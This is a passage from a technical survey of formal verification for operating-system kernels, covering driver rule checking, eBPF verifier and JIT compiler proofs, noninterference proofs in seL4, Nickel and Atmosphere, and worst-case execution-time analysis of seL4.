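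This proof does not yet guarantee that the driver works on real hardware. Nobody has verified the translator, so an error in it could let a false statement pass. The compiler's top-level theorem covers only the driver's main entry point, whereas LionsOS calls several functions repeatedly. Most importantly, Zhao and colleagues wrote the device model from the controller's documentation. If the documentation is wrong, the driver can satisfy every contract and still fail. A model checked against the circuit, of the kind Murphy and colleagues are building, would remove this dependence on the documentation.

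Efeu, presented in slides from the seL4 Summit, handles non-standard devices on the I2C bus. It describes communication in layers, the lowest of which deals with electrical levels. The next layer combines these levels into symbols such as START, in which the data line drops from 1 to 0 while the clock line stays at 1. Higher layers build bytes, then whole transactions, and finally the driver. To support an unusual device, a developer changes the layer where the device departs from the standard and reuses the others.

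Efeu generates C code, a hardware description and a model for the SPIN model checker from one specification. The developer can choose which layers run as software and which become circuits. SPIN explores every state of a finite system and requires no handwritten proof, but its results apply only to the combination of devices in the model. Another recent approach is to verify the whole system together, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did for xv6 with models of its serial port and disk.

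### Rules for the kernel interface

All these methods require a separate model for each device. Rules about the kernel interface take much less work per driver, since the same rule applies to thousands of drivers. For example, a driver must release each lock exactly once after acquiring it. This rule is a state machine with two ordinary states, locked and unlocked, and an error state. A driver reaches the error state if it acquires a lock it already holds, releases one it doesn't hold, or returns to the kernel with the lock still held.

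SLAM, developed at Microsoft Research from about 2000, checks such rules on C code. Suppose a driver contains this function, where n is an unsigned integer:

```
acquire(lock)
n = pending
if n > 0:   start_transfer(n);  release(lock)
log()                          // does not change n
if n == 0:  release(lock)
```

SLAM first builds a Boolean program, which has the same branches as the original but only true-or-false variables. At first, this program tracks only whether the driver holds the lock, so the condition in each if statement can be either true or false. SLAM searches the program and finds a path that takes both branches and releases the lock twice. It then checks the path against the C code. The alarm is false because the path would require n > 0 and n = 0 at the same time.

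SLAM rules the path out by adding a Boolean variable b that stands for n > 0. In the refined program, the first release happens only if b is true and the second only if b is false. Every path now releases the lock once, and the check succeeds. If n were a signed integer, the code would skip both branches when n is −1 and leave the lock held. SLAM would find that this path is possible in the C code and report it as a bug.

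The search always finishes because a Boolean program has finitely many variables, but the refinement cycle may not. If SLAM runs out of time or memory, it may leave the user with a false alarm. The result also depends on a model of the kernel that calls the driver's functions in every permitted order and returns every permitted answer to the driver's requests.

Microsoft built SLAM into the Static Driver Verifier (SDV), which it distributed to Windows driver developers. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) describes a version with more than 60 rules, which they had run on over 100 drivers. In 2010, Ball and colleagues reported that a redesigned engine, SLAM2, cut the false-alarm rate from 25.7% to under 4% for drivers using the older Windows driver model. For drivers using a newer framework with a simpler interface, the rate was below 0.05%.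 This suggests that the design of a kernel interface affects how well tools can check its use. During Windows 7 development, SDV found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers, even though Microsoft ran it after its other checking tools.

Microsoft replaced SDV's SLAM engine with Corral and later discontinued SDV, removing it from the driver kit for Windows 11 version 24H2. Microsoft's driver certification now relies on CodeQL, which searches code for patterns associated with bugs but doesn't attempt to prove that a rule holds on every path.

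The Linux Driver Verification project, run by the Institute for System Programming in Moscow, applies the same idea to Linux, which is a harder target because its internal driver interface changes from release to release. Both the rules and the model of the kernel therefore need constant updating. The project generates much of that model automatically and passes the combined program to general-purpose checkers such as CPAchecker. It has covered dozens of rules and led to fixes for more than a hundred bugs. The generated model can call a driver's functions in an order that the real kernel never uses, so people have to review the warnings. The project's current framework, Klever, still had new releases in the 2020s.

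A driver can pass every rule and still operate its device incorrectly. If the serial port driver writes the command before the data, it can send the wrong character while handling every lock correctly, freeing all its memory and reporting completion on time. Ryzhyk and colleagues noted in 2009 that the static tools of the time could not check how drivers use device interfaces. Rules about kernel functions can never check this, because they don't describe what a register does, so they miss the category responsible for 38% of the Linux bugs. To catch those bugs in a new driver, whether a person or an AI system wrote it, a checker also needs a model of the particular device. For the NXP Ethernet controller, that model is longer than the original C driver.

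## Verifying eBPF and other parts of Linux

Linux is too large, and changes too fast, for a proof of the whole kernel like seL4's. Researchers instead verify parts of it, and much of this work concerns eBPF, which lets users run their own programs inside the kernel. Companies use it for networking, performance tracing and security. The user compiles a program to bytecode for a simple virtual processor with eleven 64-bit registers and submits it to the kernel. The eBPF verifier examines the paths through the bytecode and accepts the program only if it can show that the program terminates and accesses only permitted memory. A just-in-time (JIT) compiler then translates the bytecode into machine code, which runs with full kernel privilege.

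An error in the eBPF verifier or compiler can give an attacker control of the kernel. The verifier might accept a program that writes outside its buffer, or the compiler might turn a safe program into machine code that writes outside its buffer. The verifier is itself ordinary C code, and no proof covers all of it.

Both components are unusually well suited to formal specification. They contain many small functions whose results depend only on their arguments, and the meaning of each eBPF instruction provides an independent standard for checking those results. The scheduler and memory manager lack these advantages because their behaviour depends on data that other processors may be changing, and their correct results are hard to define without describing a particular policy.

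### JIT compilers

Jitk (2014) was an early verified compiler for classic BPF, eBPF's much simpler predecessor. It was written in Rocq and built on CompCert, the verified C compiler. Jitk ran outside the kernel because it depended on an OCaml run-time system, an assembler and a linker (Nelson, 2025, *Retrofitting automated verification to systems code by scaling symbolic evaluation*).

*Specification and verification in the field* (Nelson, Van Geffen and colleagues, 2020) deals with the compilers that Linux actually uses. Bugs in these compilers often come from details of the target processor. For example, shifting a number right by zero places should leave it unchanged, but in the 32-bit Arm instruction that the compiler emitted, a zero in the shift field means 32, so the compiled program set the register to zero.

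Their tool, Jitterbug, takes advantage of the fact that Linux's JIT compilers translate one eBPF instruction at a time. Let S be a state of the eBPF machine and T a state of the real processor. The relation S ~ T holds if the processor's registers and stack contain the values of all initialised eBPF registers and both machines are at corresponding points in the program. In simplified form, the specification for each instruction has the same shape as the CertiKOS condition for layers, with events added:

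S ~ T ∧ (S → S′ with events e)  ⇒  ∃ T′. (T →* T′ with events e) ∧ S′ ~ T′

The events are reads and writes of shared memory and calls to kernel functions. The machine instructions emitted for an eBPF instruction must produce the same events as that instruction. Two further conditions cover the code that enters and leaves the program, which must restore any registers the kernel still needs. Nelson and his co-authors proved in Lean that if these conditions hold, the whole program's machine code returns the same value and produces the same events as its bytecode. A badly chosen ~ cannot weaken this theorem, because ~ does not appear in its statement.

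Jitterbug uses Serval, a framework for building automated verifiers, to check the conditions with an SMT solver. The solver covers every possible operand and register value, so it finds cases like the zero shift that test suites miss.

The team examined 82 bugs that Linux developers had fixed in five of these compilers between 2014 and 2020, and concluded that the specification would have caught 80 of them. Jitterbug then found 16 new bugs in the same compilers. An earlier checker, which compared only registers, had already found 15. One bug came from a misunderstanding of how far a pair of RISC-V instructions can jump, and the team's report led to a clarification in the RISC-V manual.

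The team also wrote a new compiler for 32-bit RISC-V, which Linux accepted after five rounds of review. The compiler has 1,964 lines of C, and its assumptions and invariants take 336 lines. The solver takes a median of 55 seconds for each type of eBPF instruction, fast enough to recheck the compiler during code review. Using an early version of the specification, the team missed two bugs, one of which limited programs to 32 "tail calls" (jumps to another eBPF program) instead of 33. The team found both after completing the specification.

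The proof does not apply directly to the C code in Linux. An unverified tool generates the new compiler's C code from the verified version. The team translated the C code of the five existing compilers by hand, and a mistake in that translation could hide a bug. The specification also assumes that the table recording where each instruction's machine code begins is correct, so it would have missed the other two of the 82 bugs. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the specification, so developers still need ordinary tests to check that useful programs compile.

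CertrBPF (2022) instead verifies an interpreter, which executes eBPF instructions without compiling them. The interpreter is for RIOT, an operating system for small devices. Its developers specified it in Rocq and derived C code from the specification, with a proof that programs stay isolated. Such devices often lack hardware memory protection, so isolation depends entirely on software.

### Addition with unknown bits

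The eBPF verifier tracks a set of possible values for each register because it can't run a program on every input. For the analysis to be sound, this set must contain every value the register can have when the program runs. If the set leaves one out, the verifier may approve an unsafe memory access. Extra values in the set may cause the verifier to reject a safe program.

The kernel describes each set in five ways. Four are intervals, for signed and unsigned readings of the full 64 bits and of the lower 32. The fifth is a tristate number, or tnum, which marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown. The kernel stores a tnum as two integers. The value contains the known bits, and the mask has a 1 for each unknown bit. For example, the set {1, 3} is 0?1 in binary, with value 001 and mask 010.

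Write γ(P) for the set of numbers that a tnum P represents, and ⊕ for the kernel's addition of tnums. Soundness then means:

x ∈ γ(P) ∧ y ∈ γ(Q)  ⇒  x + y ∈ γ(P ⊕ Q)

The kernel performs this addition with a few machine operations, without examining the bits one by one:

```
add(a, b):
    low   = a.value + b.value
    high  = low + a.mask + b.mask
    mask  = (low XOR high) OR a.mask OR b.mask
    value = low AND NOT mask
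```

The variable low is the sum when every unknown bit is 0, and high is the sum when every unknown bit is 1. To add {1, 3} and {1}, the function computes low = 010 and high = 100, which differ in their upper two bits. The new mask is therefore 110 and the new value is 000. The result, ??0, represents {0, 2, 4, 6}. The true sums are 2 and 4, so the result is sound but imprecise.

No better addition function could avoid this imprecision, because any tnum that contains both 2 (010) and 4 (100) must leave the upper two bits unknown. Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues (2021), in *Sound, Precise, and Fast Abstract Interpretation with Tristate Numbers*, proved that the kernel's addition and subtraction always give the most precise sound tnum. The intervals can recover some of the lost precision. Here the interval for the sum is [2, 4], which rules out 0 and 6 from {0, 2, 4, 6}.

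Multiplication is harder to verify than addition. An SMT solver could prove addition sound for 64-bit numbers, but the kernel's multiplication only up to 8 bits. Vishwanathan and colleagues therefore designed a new multiplication algorithm and proved by hand that it is sound for every width. Linux adopted it.

*Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (Edamana, Kurur and Cheramangalath, 2026) improves on that algorithm. For example, 3 × {1, 3} can equal only 3 or 9. A single unknown bit of the second factor decides whether to add a whole shifted copy of the first, but the old method treats each bit of that copy as unknown separately, so its result allows all eight odd numbers from 1 to 15. The new method calculates the total with and without the copy, 9 and 3, and then finds the smallest tnum that contains both, {1, 3, 9, 11}. For 8-bit numbers, the new algorithm gives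 the best possible tnum in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for the old one.

The new algorithm has been in Linux since version 6.18. Edamana and colleagues also proved in Rocq that it is sound for every width. They extended the proof to a modified C version that passes tnums by pointer, because their tools don't support the way the kernel passes them. The proof therefore doesn't cover the exact C functions in Linux.

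### Agni and the eBPF verifier's range analysis

The tnum operations are only part of the code that tracks register values. In Linux 5.19, this range analysis took about 2,100 lines, while *Formal Verification of the Linux Kernel eBPF Verifier Range Analysis* (Bhat and Shacham, 2022) puts the whole eBPF verifier at over 14,000. The kernel mixes the five descriptions. For example, after a bitwise AND it uses the new tnum to set the lower end of an interval. Proving the tnums and the intervals sound separately would therefore not prove that the combined code is sound.

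In *Verifying the Verifier* (2023), Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues built Agni to check them together. Agni translates the kernel's C code into logical formulas and uses a solver to search for input sets, and values within them, that violate soundness. This avoids the manual translation that Jitterbug relied on for existing compilers.

Even recent kernels failed the check at first, but the failures involved input sets that never occur in practice, because a shared function first reconciles the five descriptions. When Vishwanathan and colleagues limited the check to sets that this function can produce, the newest versions passed. Across 16 versions from 4.14 to 5.19, Agni found 27 previously unknown bugs in older kernels, which unrelated patches had since fixed. In about 97% of cases, it generated an eBPF program of at most three instructions that exposed the error.

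Agni originally took between several hours and several weeks to check every instruction (Chaignon 2024, *Agni*), but later changes made it much faster. Rutgers University's *Verifying the eBPF Verifier in the Linux Kernel with Agni* reports that Agni is now part of the kernel's continuous integration, the automatic tests that developers run on changes to the code. This is unusual for formal verification, which more often covers one fixed version of a program.

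Even so, a problem that Agni's soundness condition did not cover persisted in Linux for over three years. Suppose a register's tnum shows that the register holds exactly 15, but its interval is still [0, 15]. The program then tests whether the register is at most 10. The test must fail, but an older version of the verifier checked only the interval and so analysed the impossible branch. There it narrowed the interval to [0, 10], which contradicts the tnum. When it tried to reconcile the two, it produced [15, 10], whose lower bound is above its upper bound. It then discarded its bounds on the register and continued as if the register could hold any value.

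No real value can reach this branch, so how the verifier analyses it does not affect soundness. But analysing the branch with such loose bounds can make the verifier reject a safe program. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) reports an incident in which an entire server cluster lost connectivity after a reboot because the verifier rejected networking programs.

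Their solution is to check whether the descriptions have any value in common before continuing. For an interval [L, U] and a tnum P, let step(P, L) be the smallest number in γ(P) greater than L. The two descriptions overlap exactly when:

L ∈ γ(P)  or  step(P, L) ≤ U

In the example, 0 is not in {15}, and the next member, 15, is above 10. The sets share no members, so the verifier can skip the branch. Vishwanathan and colleagues verified the step function with Lean and Z3, and Linux has adopted it. Their full check of all five descriptions adds an average of 1.48% to the verifier's work. They also report that range analysis has passed Agni's soundness check up to Linux 7.1-rc1.

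### Proofs checked in the kernel

Even with sound operators, the verifier rejects many safe programs because it doesn't track how registers relate to one another. Suppose a program writes n bytes to an 800-byte buffer, then writes another 800 − n bytes starting at offset n. The second write can't go past the end of the buffer, but the verifier records only that n and 800 − n each lie in [0, 800]. Within those bounds, the second write could reach byte 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program.

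Two designs from 2025, BCF and VEP, let the user supply a proof instead. In BCF, the kernel first runs its normal analysis. If a safety condition C fails on a path with path condition P, the kernel constructs the formula P ∧ ¬C, which describes a run that takes the path and breaks the condition. For the buffer, ignoring conversions between 32 and 64 bits, the formula is:

0 ≤ n ≤ 800  ∧  n + (800 − n) > 800

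An SMT solver outside the kernel looks for a proof that no n satisfies the formula, and the kernel checks that proof. For this program the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. The kernel doesn't need to trust the solver, since an incorrect proof should fail the check. VEP requires more work from programmers, who have to annotate their C code. A tool outside the kernel verifies the program and compiles the annotations and proofs into the bytecode, and the kernel checks them.

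BCF's security therefore depends on its proof checker, about 5,000 lines of C. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, found 13 bugs in it while formalising its rules. Some steps accepted whatever conclusion the user supplied. Another step replaced the comparison y·a < x·a with this formula:

y ≠ x  ∧  a ≠ 0  ∧  (y < x ⇔ a > 0)

The two are equivalent for ordinary integers but not for machine arithmetic. With 8-bit signed numbers, let y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2. The product 64 · 2 wraps around to −128, which is less than 0, so the comparison is true. The replacement is false, because 2 is greater than 0 but 64 is not less than 0. The rule therefore lets a proof derive a contradiction without any assumptions. Cai and colleagues used it to build a 13-step proof that the checker accepted for any formula, including one that is always true. On a kernel with BCF's patches, such a proof could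 get an unsafe program past a safety check.

Keel, a replacement for BCF's checker, accepts a proof only if no values satisfy the formula. Its developers proved this in Lean, then proved that their C implementation follows the Lean version, has no memory errors and always finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. The last two proofs alone take about 65,000 lines. AI tools, including Claude Code, helped develop the Lean proofs and the checker. On 1,588 files from real eBPF programs, Keel and BCF's checker always reached the same verdict, and Keel checked the proofs 1.3 times faster in total. This is strong evidence that the verified checker is practical. But Keel still relies on the unverified eBPF verifier to construct the right formula. If the verifier leaves out part of the safety condition, Keel can accept a valid proof that doesn't establish that the program is safe.

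### A Rust driver in Lean

Linux also contains more than 90,000 lines of Rust. Rust prevents most memory errors, but a program can still panic, or stop at a failed check, and a panic in the kernel can crash the machine. *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) reports an attempt to rule out panics in part of Binder, the system through which Android apps communicate with system services. Any app can send data to Binder, so Binder's deserializer, which turns incoming bytes into kernel objects, must handle every possible input.

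The team first asked the code's maintainers what was worth proving. Binder's maintainer named two properties: no input from a user program may cause a panic, and when Binder cleans up, it must release exactly the objects it translated earlier. The team then used Charon and Aeneas to translate the Rust code into Lean. AI systems helped write the proofs, and Lean checked them.

So far they have proved the first property for the deserializer, which returns either a valid object or an error code for every sequence of bytes and never panics. This specification is partial, so a deserializer that always returned an error would also satisfy it. The second property, which concerns what Binder does with the objects, is still unproved.

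The result has three other caveats. Aeneas doesn't support Rust's unions, which let a program interpret the same bytes as different types. The team therefore replaced the deserializer's union with a 40-byte array, and the theorem is about this modified code. Compile-time checks confirm that the array has the same layout as the kernel's structures. The proof also assumes a fact about the function that gives the size of a type. It covers only the deserializer, not the larger part of the driver that copies data between programs.

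The team also ran the first translation step on all the Rust code in Linux. No language feature caused a failure, and 27 of the 28 failures occurred because the tools had no model of the kernel functions that the code calls. One shared model of these functions could therefore make much more of the code available for proofs, although each component would still need its own specification.

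## Proving that a kernel keeps programs isolated

A refinement proof shows that a kernel does only what its specification allows, but the specification may allow one program to spy on another. ARINC 653, an industry standard for avionics operating systems, divides a computer into partitions that may communicate only through configured channels. The standard's communication interface nevertheless contains three covert channels, which come from missing permission checks, identifiers drawn from a shared pool, and error codes that reveal too much. A kernel that implemented the standard perfectly would leak information through all three. Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Nickel*, reproduced these known leaks with an automatic verifier. They also note that the Hyperkernel proof, which some of them had worked on, shows that processes' memory is isolated but doesn't rule out covert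 channels through system calls.

Proving isolation requires separate theorems. Integrity means that a program can change only data it has the authority to write, and confidentiality means that it can learn only data it has the authority to read. Noninterference is a strict form of confidentiality that also rules out indirect leaks. For example, a system call might return "no such page" for a free page and "access denied" for a page another program is using. One program could then send another a secret bit by allocating a particular page or leaving it free, even though neither reads the other's memory.

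### Noninterference as a comparison of two runs

In Nickel, a policy consists of a set of domains, such as processes, and a relation u ↝ v, which means that information may flow from u to v. A function dom(a, s) gives the domain responsible for action a in state s. The function depends on the state because the kernel has to look up which process is running to identify the source of a system call.

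To test the policy, take any sequence of actions tr followed by an action a. Remove from tr some or all of the actions that the policy does not allow to influence the domain performing a, and call the result tr′. Noninterference requires a to return the same result in both runs:

output(run(init, tr), a) = output(run(init, tr′), a)

A policy may allow information to flow only through an intermediary. For example, it may bar an application from using the network directly but let it send data to an encryption program that can use the network. In that case, tr′ must keep any application actions whose effects can reach the network through the encryption program.

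A kernel that numbers new processes consecutively violates noninterference. For example, program B creates a process and receives the number 3. Program A, which must not communicate with B, then creates x processes, numbered 4 to x + 3. When B creates another process, it receives x + 4 and can calculate x. If x = 1, B receives 3 and 5, but without A's action it would receive 3 and 4.

### The unwinding conditions

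Checking every pair of runs directly is impossible because there are infinitely many. Unwinding conditions reduce the problem to single steps. The author of the proof defines a relation s ≈ᵤ t, which holds when states s and t look the same to domain u. With d for dom(a, s), the three main conditions are:

- Output consistency: s ≈_d t ⇒ output(s, a) = output(t, a)
- Local respect: d ↝ u is false ⇒ s ≈ᵤ step(s, a)
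- Step consistency: s ≈ᵤ t ∧ s ≈_d t ⇒ step(s, a) ≈ᵤ step(t, a)

Under these conditions, an action's result depends only on what its own domain can see, and an action that is not allowed to influence u changes nothing u can see. If an action is allowed to influence u, the change in u's view depends only on what u and the acting domain could already see. The states s and t need only satisfy the kernel's invariants. The relation ≈ᵤ must also be an equivalence relation, and states that look the same must agree on which domain is acting and which flows are allowed.

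The proof that this is enough compares the runs of tr and tr′, which start in the same state. When both runs perform an action, step consistency keeps their states equivalent for the observer. When only the full run performs it, local respect ensures that the observer sees no change. Step consistency requires the same equivalence for every domain that can still influence the observer later, so the proof maintains it for those domains too. At the end, output consistency gives equal results.

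The leaky call, spawn, has this specification:

output(s, spawn) = next;  next′ = next + 1

A's call to spawn may not influence B, so local respect requires the states before and after it to look the same to B. Output consistency then requires B's next call to return the same number in both states, but the numbers differ by one. If B's view includes the counter, local respect fails, and if it doesn't, output consistency fails. No choice of ≈ can satisfy both conditions, so the interface has to change. One solution is to give each process d its own counter and use pairs as process identifiers:

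output(s, spawn) = (d, next_d);  next_d′ = next_d + 1

A's calls now change only A's counter, which B cannot see, but this closes only the leak through process numbers. If all processes share one pool of memory, A can still use up the last page, and B will notice when its own request fails. Fixed quotas prevent this, but a low quota restricts programs and a high one wastes memory. Instead of keeping separate counters, some systems encrypt identifiers to make them unpredictable. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues consider the remaining leak negligible in practice, but it still violates noninterference, and a proof would require reasoning about probabilities.

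### Integrity in seL4

Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011), proved that seL4 limits what each program can change. Their policy is a graph whose nodes are labels for groups of kernel objects and whose edges are kinds of authority, such as Read, Write and Send. When a program with label L makes a system call, every object x must meet at least one of these conditions, in simplified form:

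x has label L;  x′ = x;  the policy permits L to make this particular change to x

For example, L may place a message in another thread's registers if that thread is waiting at an endpoint that L may send to. A second theorem, authority confinement, shows that the capabilities in the system never grant more authority than the policy allows. Without it, a program could acquire write access to an object and then change it legitimately.

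Sewell and colleagues illustrate the integrity theorem with a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks with different security classifications. The router inside it is a large, untrusted copy of Linux. The theorem limits what the router can change without anyone having to examine its code. A small manager component needs access to both networks to switch between them, and has too much authority for the theorem to apply, so its code needs a separate proof.

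The theorem also requires that components share a label if they can pass capabilities to one another, so it does not prove that such components are protected from each other. The proof took about 10 person-months and required no changes to the kernel.

### How refinement can destroy confidentiality

Integrity carries over from the specification to the code because it restricts each run separately. Confidentiality compares runs, so refinement can break it. *End-to-End Verification of Information-Flow Security for C and Assembly Programs* (Costanzo, Shao and Gu, 2016) gives the example of a program that prints true or false at random, which reveals nothing about a secret bit x. A second program that always prints x refines the first, since the first could have printed either value. In a kernel, a specification that lets an allocator return any free page creates the same danger, because the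 code could choose the page based on another program's secret.

*seL4*, the 2013 paper by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, avoids the problem by proving confidentiality with a definition that refinement preserves. The definition rules out any free choice whose outcome a program can observe, so the team had to make parts of the abstract specification more precise. This took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. They also added a scheduler that gives each partition fixed time slices in a fixed order, with priorities applying only within a partition. Some free choices remain, such as how the kernel assigns the hardware's address-space numbers, but no program can observe them. The team could then prove the property about the abstract specification, which they estimate took about a tenth of the effort of proving it directly about the C code.

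Nickel excludes nondeterminism from the interface specification. A designer can instead let the program choose which page to allocate (as in Hyperkernel), specify the exact allocation algorithm, or use only virtual addresses in the interface.

### Confidentiality in seL4 and its configuration

The seL4 theorem uses a variant of noninterference called nonleakage. If two reachable states agree on the scheduler's data and on the contents of every partition allowed to influence partition p during the next n steps, then p's contents must be the same in both cases after those steps. Nonleakage hides the contents of other partitions but not when they ran, which every partition may know from the fixed schedule.

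The local respect part of the proof follows from the integrity theorem, since a partition that may not affect p leaves p unchanged. One-way notifications were one of the hardest parts. The kernel has to read the channel's state to deliver a notification, and the proof must show that the sender learns nothing from this, not even whether anyone is waiting.

The theorem treats all programs as malicious and allows them to cooperate, but it applies only to systems configured in a particular way:

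- The first user program sets up the partitions and their channels correctly and then destroys itself.
- Only the timer interrupt is enabled, so drivers must repeatedly check their devices.
- Devices do not use DMA, and partitions cannot communicate through external devices.
- Partitions cannot pass capabilities to each other.
- No partition can destroy a channel that connects it to another.

The last rule is needed because seL4 deletes an object when its last capability disappears. Deleting a capability could therefore reveal whether another partition still holds one. To prevent this, the set-up program places a spare copy of every cross-partition capability where no partition can reach it. Other kernel services remain available inside a partition, which can even run Linux. But programs within a partition get no confidentiality from each other. The seL4 project's guide says that the guarantee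 holds between the scheduler's domains, not between arbitrary threads.

The proof does not cover timing channels. It could also miss leaks through hardware state that the kernel never reads. Murray and colleagues give the example of porting the kernel to a processor with extra registers. If the kernel failed to clear them when switching partitions, the next partition could read the old values, yet the theorem might still hold because the model contains no such registers.

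### Four other approaches to isolation

The table compares the seL4 proof with three later ones. NiKOS and NiStar are kernels that Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues verified with Nickel.

| Proof | Permitted flows | Method | What the observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2013) | derived from the access-control graph | unwinding on the abstract specification in Isabelle, then refinement to C | data the partition can read or that system calls reveal to it; timer ticks |
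| mCertiKOS (2016) | none between user processes | unwinding on system call specifications in Rocq, then simulation down to assembly | each process's part of the abstract state; an output buffer at the assembly level |
| NiKOS and NiStar (2018) | NiKOS: between each process and the scheduler; NiStar: set by labels | unwinding and refinement, both checked by Z3 | results of the domain's own actions |
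| Atmosphere (2025) | between containers A and V and between B and V, but not A and B | unwinding on system call contracts in Verus | quotas, address spaces, endpoints, process states and return values |

Costanzo and colleagues disabled explicit messages between processes in mCertiKOS. They also had to handle code that briefly violates a condition on individual steps. Suppose Alice may see `a` but not `b`, and a function runs `a = b` followed by `a = x + y`. The first line puts a secret in `a`, but the second overwrites it before Alice can observe it. At the assembly level, they therefore compare the outputs of whole runs instead of requiring every intermediate state to look the same.

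NiKOS copies the interface of mCertiKOS with one correction. The mCertiKOS specification of spawn treats loading a program file as having no effect, although the code allocates pages and uses up the process's quota. In NiKOS, spawn creates an empty address space, and the kernel loads each page when the program first needs it.

NiStar supports more flexible policies. Each object has a set of secrecy tags S, a set of integrity tags I and, for some objects, a set of tags O that it owns. Information may flow from object 1 to object 2 when:

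S₁ − O₁ ⊆ S₂ ∪ O₂  ∧  I₂ − O₂ ⊆ I₁ ∪ O₁

Suppose Alice marks her files with a secrecy tag and runs an untrusted spellchecker that carries the same tag. The spellchecker can read the files but cannot send them to the network, which lacks the tag. It can send misspelled words to Alice's terminal program because that program owns the tag and may remove it. When the researchers replaced NiStar's scheduler with an ordinary round-robin one, Nickel found a counterexample in which a program could change how often another program ran by creating many processes.

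Komodo (2017) applies noninterference to enclaves, which are protected programs isolated even from the operating system.

Chen and colleagues prove isolation in Atmosphere for one arrangement. Containers A and B are untrusted and may make any system call with any arguments. V is a verified single-threaded program that serves both containers and never passes pages or endpoints from one to the other. Two invariants state that A and B share no mapped pages and no endpoints.

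Chen and colleagues' version of output consistency is weaker than Nickel's. It requires equal results only from identical kernel states, so a deterministic call such as the leaky spawn would pass. Their step consistency condition excludes such leaks by requiring that a call from A not affect the result of any call from B. The theorem covers only system calls. A different arrangement of communicating containers needs its own statement and proof, although Chen and colleagues expect such proofs to be similar.

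### Isolation as a target for grading

An isolation policy is much shorter than a functional specification. The policy for NiKOS takes 14 lines, compared with 82 for its interface specification and 343 for its implementation. For NiStar the figures are 26, 714 and 3,155. The policy doesn't mention page tables or queues, so the same policy can apply to kernels with different internal designs. In Nickel, a reviewer doesn't have to trust the invariants or the relation ≈, because any choice that satisfies the conditions proves noninterference. An AI system could therefore supply both without weakening the result. In seL4, the theorem is stated in terms of what each partition can see, so a reviewer has to check that definition too.

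However, a kernel whose system calls all return 0 and leave the state unchanged also satisfies these theorems. All three unwinding conditions hold, and so does seL4's integrity property, since x′ = x for every object. A policy can also be too permissive. If it allows every flow, every system that Nickel can model satisfies it. Even the NiKOS policy lets information pass from one process to another through the scheduler.

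A kernel that does nothing keeps programs isolated, so isolation can be used to grade a kernel only if the kernel is also required to do useful work. A functional specification can set that requirement by defining when each call must succeed. Running real programs is weaker evidence, but it rules out a kernel that does nothing. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues, for example, ran a web server on NiStar, along with an emulator that boots Linux.

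## Worst-case execution time and timing leaks

None of the kernel specifications described so far covers time. They relate the state before a call to the state after it, so a system call can take a microsecond or an hour and still satisfy them. Termination proofs show only that a call eventually returns, and the bound on waiting for a lock in CertiKOS is measured in loop iterations, not seconds. In his lecture slides *seL4 and LionsOS* (2025), Heiser notes that nobody has proved any temporal property of seL4, not even that its scheduler observes priorities.

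Users may need two separate guarantees about time. A real-time system, such as a brake controller, needs an upper bound on delay, while a system that handles secrets needs delays that don't depend on them. For example, a kernel may be required to answer a program within 500 microseconds. If it takes 100 microseconds when another program's secret bit is 0 and 200 when the bit is 1, it meets the limit but leaks the bit. If it always takes 600 microseconds, it leaks nothing through its response time but exceeds the limit.

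### How to calculate a worst-case bound

The worst-case execution time (WCET) of a piece of code is an upper bound on how long it can run on given hardware. Measurements alone can't establish it, because tests may miss the slowest combination of inputs and cache contents. *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel* (Blackham, Shi and colleagues, 2011) mentions measurement-based bounds for the real-time system RTLinux that later proved wrong.

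Static analysis calculates the bound from the machine code without running it. A tool splits the code into basic blocks, which are sequences of instructions that always run from beginning to end, and builds a control-flow graph showing which block can follow which. A model of the processor then gives each block i a worst-case cost cᵢ. Finally, an integer linear programming solver looks for the execution counts xᵢ that make the total time as large as possible:

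maximise Σ cᵢxᵢ

The graph constrains the counts, since the code must leave each block as often as it enters. Further constraints limit loop iterations and exclude paths the code can never take.

Suppose a function has an entry block that costs 10 cycles, followed by a loop of at most 8 rounds. Each round takes either a cheap branch, at 20 cycles, or an expensive one, at 50. With a and b for the number of cheap and expensive rounds, the problem is:

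maximise 10 + 20a + 50b,  where a + b ≤ 8

The solver returns 410 cycles, with b = 8. But suppose the expensive branch sets up a table that later rounds reuse, so the branch can run only once. Adding the constraint b ≤ 1 gives a = 7 and a bound of 10 + 140 + 50 = 200 cycles. The first bound was safe but about twice as high as necessary. An incorrect constraint is more dangerous than a missing one, because if the expensive branch could run twice, the function could take 230 cycles and exceed the 200-cycle bound.

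Each block's execution time is also hard to determine because it depends on what ran before. On the processor that Blackham and colleagues used, a read that misses the cache takes about 100 cycles. Their tool, Chronos, classifies each instruction fetch as definitely a hit, definitely a miss or unclear, and an unclear fetch may take as long as a miss. The processor also chooses at random which cache entry to replace, so the analysis had to treat the 32 KiB caches as if they held only 8 KiB.

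### The 2011 analysis of seL4

seL4 checks for interrupts at only a few points, so an interrupt that arrives just after the kernel starts work may have to wait until the next check or the return to user code. The worst-case delay is the time to run the longest such stretch of code, plus the time to deliver the interrupt.

Blackham and colleagues calculated this delay for an 800 MHz Arm Cortex-A8. They switched off branch prediction and the second-level cache, which their processor model did not include. The kernel has 2,384 basic blocks, but a block's execution time can depend on which function called it. The analysis therefore treated every call separately, which produced about 400,000 blocks. The solver took around four hours.

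An early run exposed delays with no fixed limit. The original scheduler left blocked threads in its queues until it came across them, so it might have to remove any number of them before finding a thread that could run. The team changed it to keep only runnable threads in the queues, and added interrupt checks to the creation and deletion of objects. The 2011 bounds apply to this modified kernel, which the correctness proof didn't yet cover.

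| Kernel entry | Calculated bound (µs) | Longest observed time (µs) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any system call | 1,634.8 | 305.2 | 5.4 |
| Message and scheduling calls only | 387.4 | 46.4 | 8.2 |
| Page fault | 175.5 | 18.9 | 9.3 |
| Interrupt | 104.7 | 13.1 | 8.0 |

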